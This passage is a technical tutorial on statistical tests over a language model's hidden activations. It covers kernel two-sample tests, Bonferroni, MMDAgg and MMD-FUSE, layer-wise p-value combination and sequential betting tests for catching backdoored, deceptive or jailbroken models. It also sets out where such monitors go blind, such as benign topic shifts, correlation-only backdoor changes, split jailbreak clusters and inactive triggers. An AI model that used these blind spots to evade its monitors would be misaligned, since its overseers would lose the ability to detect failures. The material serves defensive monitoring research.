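where $\mu_X$ and $\mu_Y$ are the average outputs and $n$ and $m$ are the group sizes. An operator could similarly fit a deep kernel to last month's traffic, or to several planted changes, and use the whole of this week's window for the test. The test would then be tuned to old differences, and a new failure might not resemble them.

#### The largest difference is often benign

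A fitted test finds whatever difference best separates the batches, whether or not that difference matters. Suppose a new school year moves the average activation by 2 noise units along a topic direction, while a fine-tune moves it by 0.5 along a perpendicular direction associated with deception. The direction that best separates the batches is only 14 degrees from the topic direction. The fine-tune increases the maximum separation from 2 to about 2.06, so the alarm would look almost the same without it.

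Even a flexible classifier trained to tell new conversations from reference ones can still rely on benign changes in topic. Once it can recognise most new conversations by topic, learning anything else does little to reduce its training loss. More data makes both harmful and benign differences easier to detect. Using fixed prompts avoids changes in topic, and for live traffic the operator can match the reference sample to the monitored window by topic. The operator can also project out known benign directions before fitting, but this discards any part of a harmful change that lies along them.

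Operators can also look at which conversations caused the alarm. Javanbakhat and colleagues score each item by how much the statistic falls when it is removed. In one check, they compared 200 squares with a mixed group of 40 squares and 160 ellipses. The ellipses tended to have positive scores, and the squares in the mixed group tended to have negative ones. Removing the highest-scoring items made the difference between the groups less significant, as expected. With activations, the highest-scoring conversations might all be about homework, which would suggest a benign shift but would not rule out a smaller harmful one.

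### An adaptive test for attack traffic

*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, presented at ICML 2026, applies an adaptive test to a language model's hidden-state activations. The test is designed for attackers who refine a jailbreak over many attempts until it evades every filter that checks one prompt at a time. It compares a batch of incoming prompts with an attack-free reference sample, and returns an anomaly score and the features that distinguish the batch. It requires no examples of attacks.

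The adaptive test detected a collection of jailbreaks for Llama 3 significantly better than standard two-sample tests did. This suggests that the attacks differ from normal traffic in a structured way that the test can detect, since fitting would not help if the mean shifted in an arbitrary direction and the noise were equal in every direction.

The features also separated the jailbreaks into those that embed the request in scaffolding, such as an elaborate scenario, and those that state it directly. The two groups lie along nearly orthogonal directions, so a monitor that tracks only one refusal direction could miss much of one group.

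Attacks are also harder to detect from the average activation when they form two groups that move activations in different directions. Suppose 5% of prompts are attacks, and each moves its activation by 10 noise units. If they all move it in the same direction, the average shifts by 0.5 units, and a kernel test in 4,096 dimensions needs about 1,800 activations per batch. If they divide equally between two perpendicular directions, the average shifts by only 0.35 units, and the test needs roughly twice as many activations.

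The same two groups appear in benign prompts, so the features seem to reflect at least partly the form of a prompt, not only its intent. If a popular website published a template for writing better prompts, the scaffolding feature could rise across thousands of harmless conversations. An operator could include many harmless templated prompts in the reference sample so that a change of format alone doesn't trigger an alarm.

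## Watching several spaces under one false-alarm rate

An operator who can't predict where a failure will show up can run two tests on every window: a sensitive one along a few named directions and a broad one on the rest of the space. To build the broad test, the operator whitens the activations and removes the directions that the sensitive test measures. In whitened coordinates $z$, the reading along a named direction $d$ is $(\Sigma^{1/2}d)^{\top}z$ plus a constant, so the direction to remove is $\Sigma^{1/2}d$, not $d$.

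Together, the two tests cover every direction at that layer, but they miss changes in how the named directions vary with the rest. In the earlier backdoor example, a trigger direction and a compliance direction became correlated while each varied as much as before. If compliance is a named direction and the trigger isn't, the data for each test keep exactly the same distribution. Running the broad test on the whole whitened space is therefore safer. The seven extra dimensions, out of 4,096, barely reduce its power, and with enough data it can detect the new correlation.

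### Splitting the rate with Bonferroni

Two tests that each have a 5% false-alarm rate can together raise false alarms almost 10% of the time. The Bonferroni correction keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below $\alpha$ by running each of $K$ tests at $\alpha/K$. This works however the tests depend on one another, because the probability of at least one false alarm is never more than the sum of the separate probabilities, and that sum is $\alpha$.

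A stricter threshold requires more data. In a high-dimensional kernel test with a small shift, the signal-to-noise ratio grows in proportion to the sample size $n$, so power is about $\Phi(cn-z_{\alpha})$ for some constant $c$. Reaching 80% power requires $cn=z_{\alpha}+0.84$. If only one of the $K$ spaces shows the shift, the sample size grows by the factor

$$\frac{n_K}{n_1}=\frac{z_{\alpha/K}+0.84}{z_{\alpha}+0.84}.$$

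| Spaces tested | False-alarm rate for each | Extra samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | none |
| 2 | 2.5% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 37% |
| 32 | 0.16% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 90% |

The increase is larger for a test along one known direction, because the signal-to-noise ratio grows only with $\sqrt n$. The factors are then squared, so watching two spaces takes 27% more samples and watching 32 takes 133% more.

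The loss from testing only the wrong space can be far greater. For a shift of 1 noise unit, the next table uses the earlier power expression to compare a test on seven named directions, a test on all 4,096 whitened dimensions, and the original proposal, which tests the named directions and the remainder at 2.5% each.

| Activations per batch | Location of the shift | Named only | Full space only | Named and remainder |
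|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Named directions | over 99% | 14% | over 99% |
| 100 | Elsewhere | 5% | 14% | 11% |
| 520 | Named directions | over 99% | 88% | over 99% |
| 520 | Elsewhere | 5% | 88% | 81% |

Adding the named test lowers the broad test's power by a few percentage points and makes some shifts detectable with a fifth of the data. But with only 100 activations per batch, an operator still has little chance of detecting a shift that nobody named.

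Testing all 32 layers needs 53% more samples than testing only the best one, but the operator would have to know which layer is best. Testing a single wrong layer needs more samples than testing all 32 if the shift there, in noise units, is less than about 81% as large as at the best layer. The best layer for detecting Min and colleagues' backdoors ranged from 3 to 45, so an operator who guesses could easily pick such a layer.

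The operator can also split the rate unevenly. Giving the named test 4% and the broad test 1% raises the sample sizes they need by about 4% and 27%, respectively. The operator has to fix the split before looking at the window, or the 5% guarantee no longer holds.

Stricter thresholds also require more shuffles. A permutation test with B shuffles cannot return a p-value (the probability of a statistic at least this large when nothing has changed) below 1/(B + 1). With 500 shuffles, that minimum is 0.0020, which is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0016 for 32 layers, so the monitor could never raise an alarm. It needs at least 639 shuffles.

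### Calibrating the tests together

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when tests overlap. With independent results from 32 layers, the overall false-alarm rate would be 4.9%, close to the target. If all 32 layers gave identical results, the rate would be only 0.16%, and the operator would have collected 53% more data than necessary.

Schrab, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test*, avoid much of this waste by measuring the overlap. Their test, MMDAgg, combines MMD tests that use different kernels:

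1. Choose a set of kernels and give each a positive weight $w_k$, with the weights summing to at most 1.
2. Shuffle the pooled data many times, and compute every kernel's MMD on each shuffle. This gives a threshold for each kernel at any false-alarm rate.
3. Use a second set of shuffles to estimate how often at least one kernel would exceed its threshold if kernel $k$ ran at the rate $u\,w_k$. Find the largest $u$ that keeps this overall rate at or below $\alpha$.
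4. Raise an alarm if any kernel exceeds its adjusted threshold on the real data.

Step 3 uses the same shuffle for every kernel, so it accounts for the dependence between them. If the kernels all agree, each can run at almost the full 5%. Schrab and colleagues prove that the overall false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$ for any sample size. They also show that, with enough shuffles, the probability of a miss is at most that of the best single test run at the rate $\alpha w_k/2$, plus a small allowance. So one good kernel among many bad ones is enough for high power if its weight is not too small.

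In simulations by Schrab and colleagues that added small bumps to a uniform distribution, MMDAgg did slightly better than a test that used extra data to choose its bandwidth. When it combined Gaussian and Laplace kernels, MMDAgg detected 43% of the image shifts from *Failing Loudly* with 100 images and 65% with 1,000. The original kernel test on raw pixels had detected 28% and 55%. In three further experiments, increasing the number of kernels up to 12,000 did not reduce MMDAgg's power.

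To extend MMDAgg to several layers, an operator can define a kernel for each layer and shuffle whole conversations, keeping each conversation's activations together. The false-alarm guarantee still holds. MMDAgg could increase to 12,000 kernels without losing power, but this may not be true across layers, because most of those kernels differed only slightly in bandwidth, whereas two distant layers can give completely different results.

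#### One statistic instead of many

Biggs, Schrab and Gretton (2023), in *MMD-FUSE*, merge the kernels into one number and so need only one threshold. Taking the largest MMD would also give a valid test, but *Classical and quantum kernel fusion for two-sample testing* (2025) explains why this can lose power: the maximum rises as kernels are added, whether or not they are relevant, and the scale of the MMD varies with the bandwidth. MMD-FUSE deals with both problems as follows:

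1. Divide each kernel's squared MMD by $\sqrt{N_k}$, a measure of the kernel's typical size on the pooled data.
2. Combine the $r$ results with a soft maximum, which gives the largest values most of the weight:

$$\mathrm{FUSE}=\frac1\lambda\log\!\left(\frac1r\sum_{k=1}^{r}\exp\!\left(\lambda\,\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2_k}{\sqrt{N_k}}\right)\right).$$

3. Recompute this number on every shuffle, and raise an alarm if the real value exceeds the 95th percentile.

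The permutation test controls the false-alarm rate. Biggs and colleagues prove that, with $r$ kernels, the MMD needed for reliable detection includes a penalty of at most $\log r$, and less when several kernels detect the shift. The number of kernels can therefore grow a lot before the penalty matters much.

CIFAR-10.1 is a second set of photographs that other researchers collected to match CIFAR-10. With 2,021 images from each set, MMD-FUSE detected the difference in 93.7% of trials, MMDAgg in 88.3%, and a single kernel with the median bandwidth in 67.8%. A deep kernel, which had to use about half the images for training, reached 74.4%. However, the deep kernel performed best on photographs of galaxies when the sample was large, so fitting the space to the data can still be worthwhile.

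MMD-FUSE also takes less computation than MMDAgg. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026), which uses both methods as baselines, runs MMDAgg with two sets of 1,999 resamples and MMD-FUSE with one set of 1,999 permutations.

Biggs and colleagues also show that an operator can learn features from all the data without splitting it, as long as the learning method does not use the batch labels. Shuffling those labels then leaves the features unchanged, so the permutation test remains valid. An operator could therefore fit PCA, whitening or an SAE to the pooled activations. A very large shift would inflate the pooled variance along its own direction, so whitening would partly shrink the shift, but a shift that large is easy to detect anyway.

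### Combining p-values across layers

Detectors that score one input at a time can't shuffle batches, so they compare each score with scores from held-out normal inputs. This gives one p-value per layer, $q_1,\dots,q_m$, and these can be combined in several ways. Fisher's statistic, $-2\sum_i\log q_i$, grows when many layers show moderate evidence. Simes's statistic is the smallest value of $m\,q_{(i)}/i$, where $q_{(i)}$ is the $i$th smallest p-value, and it responds to strong evidence even when only a few layers show it.

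The textbook threshold for Fisher's statistic assumes independence. With 32 identical layers, it would raise a false alarm 27% of the time instead of 5%. Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021), in *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection*, correct for this by calibrating the final statistic on held-out data:

1. Take the maximum activation of each channel (one of the feature maps in an image network's layer) and convert it to a p-value.
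2. Combine the channels in each layer with Simes's statistic and convert the result to a p-value.
3. Combine the layers with Fisher's statistic.
4. Compare the result with its values on held-out normal images to obtain a valid final p-value.

The method detected an average of 96.4% of unfamiliar images at a 5% false-alarm rate, across 18 combinations of network and image collections. The best of several single-layer versions detected 64.7%, but those versions used only layers near the end of the network, so part of the gain may come from including earlier layers. For this benchmark, Haroush and colleagues estimated the p-values from training images, which breaks the formal guarantee. They report that detection hardly changed when they used held-out images instead.

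Adding layers can also reduce power. Each uninformative layer adds noise to Fisher's statistic, and every added layer increases $m$, the factor by which Simes's statistic multiplies the smallest p-value.

Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use a rule that needs no calibration of the combined statistic. It sorts $K$ p-values and raises an alarm if, for any $i$,

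$$q_{(i)}\le\frac{\alpha\,i}{K\,(1+\epsilon)\sum_{j=1}^{K}1/j}.$$

The sum over $1/j$ allows for any dependence between the scores, and the factor $1+\epsilon$ allows for a finite calibration sample. If that sample is large enough, the false-alarm rate stays below $\alpha$ with high probability for the operator's particular sample, not just on average over all possible samples.

The protection makes a shift harder to detect when only one layer responds. With 32 scores, $\alpha=0.05$ and $\epsilon=1$, that layer's p-value has to be below about 0.00019, compared with 0.0016 under Bonferroni. The operator would need almost 5,200 calibration inputs for a p-value that small to be possible.

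Magesh and colleagues mainly gained consistency by combining a score from the classifier's outputs with Mahalanobis distances and another score, both computed at several layers. At a 10% false-alarm rate on a network trained on CIFAR-10, the combination detected 97.0% to 98.0% of images from four unfamiliar collections. The Mahalanobis distance at one late layer detected 82.8% to 91.0%, and the output score alone detected 73.2% to 81.2%.

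*p-DkNN* (2022) instead averages p-values across layers. Vovk and Wang proved that twice the average is a valid p-value however the layers depend on each other. Averaging works well for failures that appear at most layers, but a very low p-value at one layer would barely change the average if the other 32 were ordinary, so Bonferroni is better for failures that appear at only one layer.

### Testing every week

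A monitor that runs weekly at a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, assuming independent weeks. If an alarm only triggers a quick behavioural test, two or three false alarms a year may be acceptable. If an alarm takes a model offline, the operator will probably want to control the rate over the whole year.

Bonferroni can do this too. With two spaces and 52 weeks, each test runs at a false-alarm rate of about 0.05%, which requires 67% more data per window than one test at 5%. With 32 layers, the increase is 95%. Splitting the rate equally across weeks requires a fixed end date. For an open-ended monitor, week $t$ can receive the fraction $6/(\pi^2t^2)$ of the total rate, since these fractions sum to 1 over all weeks. But by week 52, the test would run at a rate of about one in 89,000.

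The betting test that Richter and colleagues apply to model outputs handles repeated checks better because it accumulates evidence, which it records as wealth. When nothing has changed, this wealth cannot grow on average, so by Ville's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching the threshold of 20.

An operator could adapt it to activations by giving the betting network two activations at a time, one from the reference distribution and one from new traffic. The network's outputs have to stay between −½ and ½ so that no single bet can wipe out the wealth. Each bet also needs a fresh reference conversation, because the network could otherwise learn quirks of a small reference sample and bet on those.

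To cover several spaces, the operator can bet in each one separately and average the wealth. Without a shift, the average is not expected to grow, so the threshold of 20 still gives a 5% false-alarm rate, however the spaces depend on each other. If only one of $K$ spaces shows the shift, its wealth has to reach about $20K$. When wealth grows at a steady exponential rate, this takes 23% longer with two spaces and 116% longer with 32 than betting in that space alone.

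Sequential tests have two drawbacks for a long-running monitor. First, losing bets can shrink the wealth before a change occurs. If the wealth has fallen to 0.01, it has to grow 2,000-fold instead of 20-fold to raise an alarm, which takes about two and a half times as long. Restarting the test periodically limits this delay, but the false-alarm rate must then be divided among the restarts. Second, a test with no tolerance will eventually raise an alarm for any lasting benign shift that its bets can exploit. Richter and colleagues' tolerance $\varepsilon$ prevents this for shifts below a chosen size.

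### Checking the monitor with planted shifts

Before relying on a set of spaces, an operator can measure what it detects:

1. Run the complete monitor on pairs of trusted samples that it has not used for fitting or calibration. The overall false-alarm rate should match the target.
2. Add a shift of known direction and size, such as 0.1, 0.5 or 1 noise unit, to one sample in each pair. Record how often each space raises an alarm, and how often at least one does.
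3. Apply the shift to only 10% or 50% of the activations, since a real failure may affect only some conversations.
4. Repeat the test on copies of the model with known harmful fine-tunes.

Estimating a power of 80% with a standard error of 2 percentage points takes 400 repetitions of each condition, each with fresh samples. Estimating a false-alarm rate near 5% with a standard error of half a point takes about 2,000. Richter and colleagues used fewer repetitions in a similar test of model outputs, with 48 for each fine-tuned checkpoint and 24 for each unchanged model.

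The operator should also rotate the planted shift out of the monitored directions. If $u$ is a kept direction and $v$ a discarded one, both of length 1 in whitened coordinates, the shift is

$$\delta(\theta)=a\,(u\cos\theta+v\sin\theta).$$

The shift's length $a$ stays the same as it rotates from 0 degrees, where it lies entirely within the named directions, to 90, where it lies entirely outside them. With 520 activations per batch and $a=1$, a test on seven named directions should have about 89% power at 75 degrees, 19% at 85 and 5% at 90. Adding a test on the remainder should raise these to about 97%, 83% and 81%. If the measured power falls faster than this, the noise is probably larger than the operator assumed, or the covariance estimate is poor.

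Adding shifts directly to stored activations tests only the statistics, because the model's later layers never process the shifts. To find out whether a change at layer 10 is still visible at layer 20, the operator has to add it during the forward pass. Using a fine-tuned copy of the model is more realistic still, because fine-tuning can change the variances and correlations of activations as well as their means.

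The operator also needs separate runs for benign shifts. These can change the topic, language, prompt length or format, or use a copy of the model fine-tuned on harmless data, while recording how often each space raises an alarm. Controlling the false-alarm rate doesn't limit these nuisance alarms, because the activations really have changed. Lowering $\alpha$ only delays them until the window is larger. If the broad test raises an alarm whenever homework season starts, the operator can match the reference sample by topic, run that test only on fixed prompts, or treat its alarms as a reason to investigate.

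Detecting every planted failure is only weak evidence that a monitor will detect failures of a different kind. If a monitor detects all 20 of 20 planted failures, the operator can be 95% confident that it would detect at least 86% of failures drawn at random from the same source, but real failures come from other sources. The operator knows the trigger for a planted backdoor, whereas a real backdoor may stay inactive on every test prompt. A model that learned to deceive during ordinary training may also represent deception differently from one that an operator fine-tuned to lie.

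Planting more shifts would widen the range of known failures, but it can't guarantee detection of unknown ones. Magesh and colleagues point out that nobody can guarantee a detector's power without information about the anomalies it will face. Haroush and colleagues suggest maintaining a set of specialised detectors and updating it as new kinds of anomaly appear.
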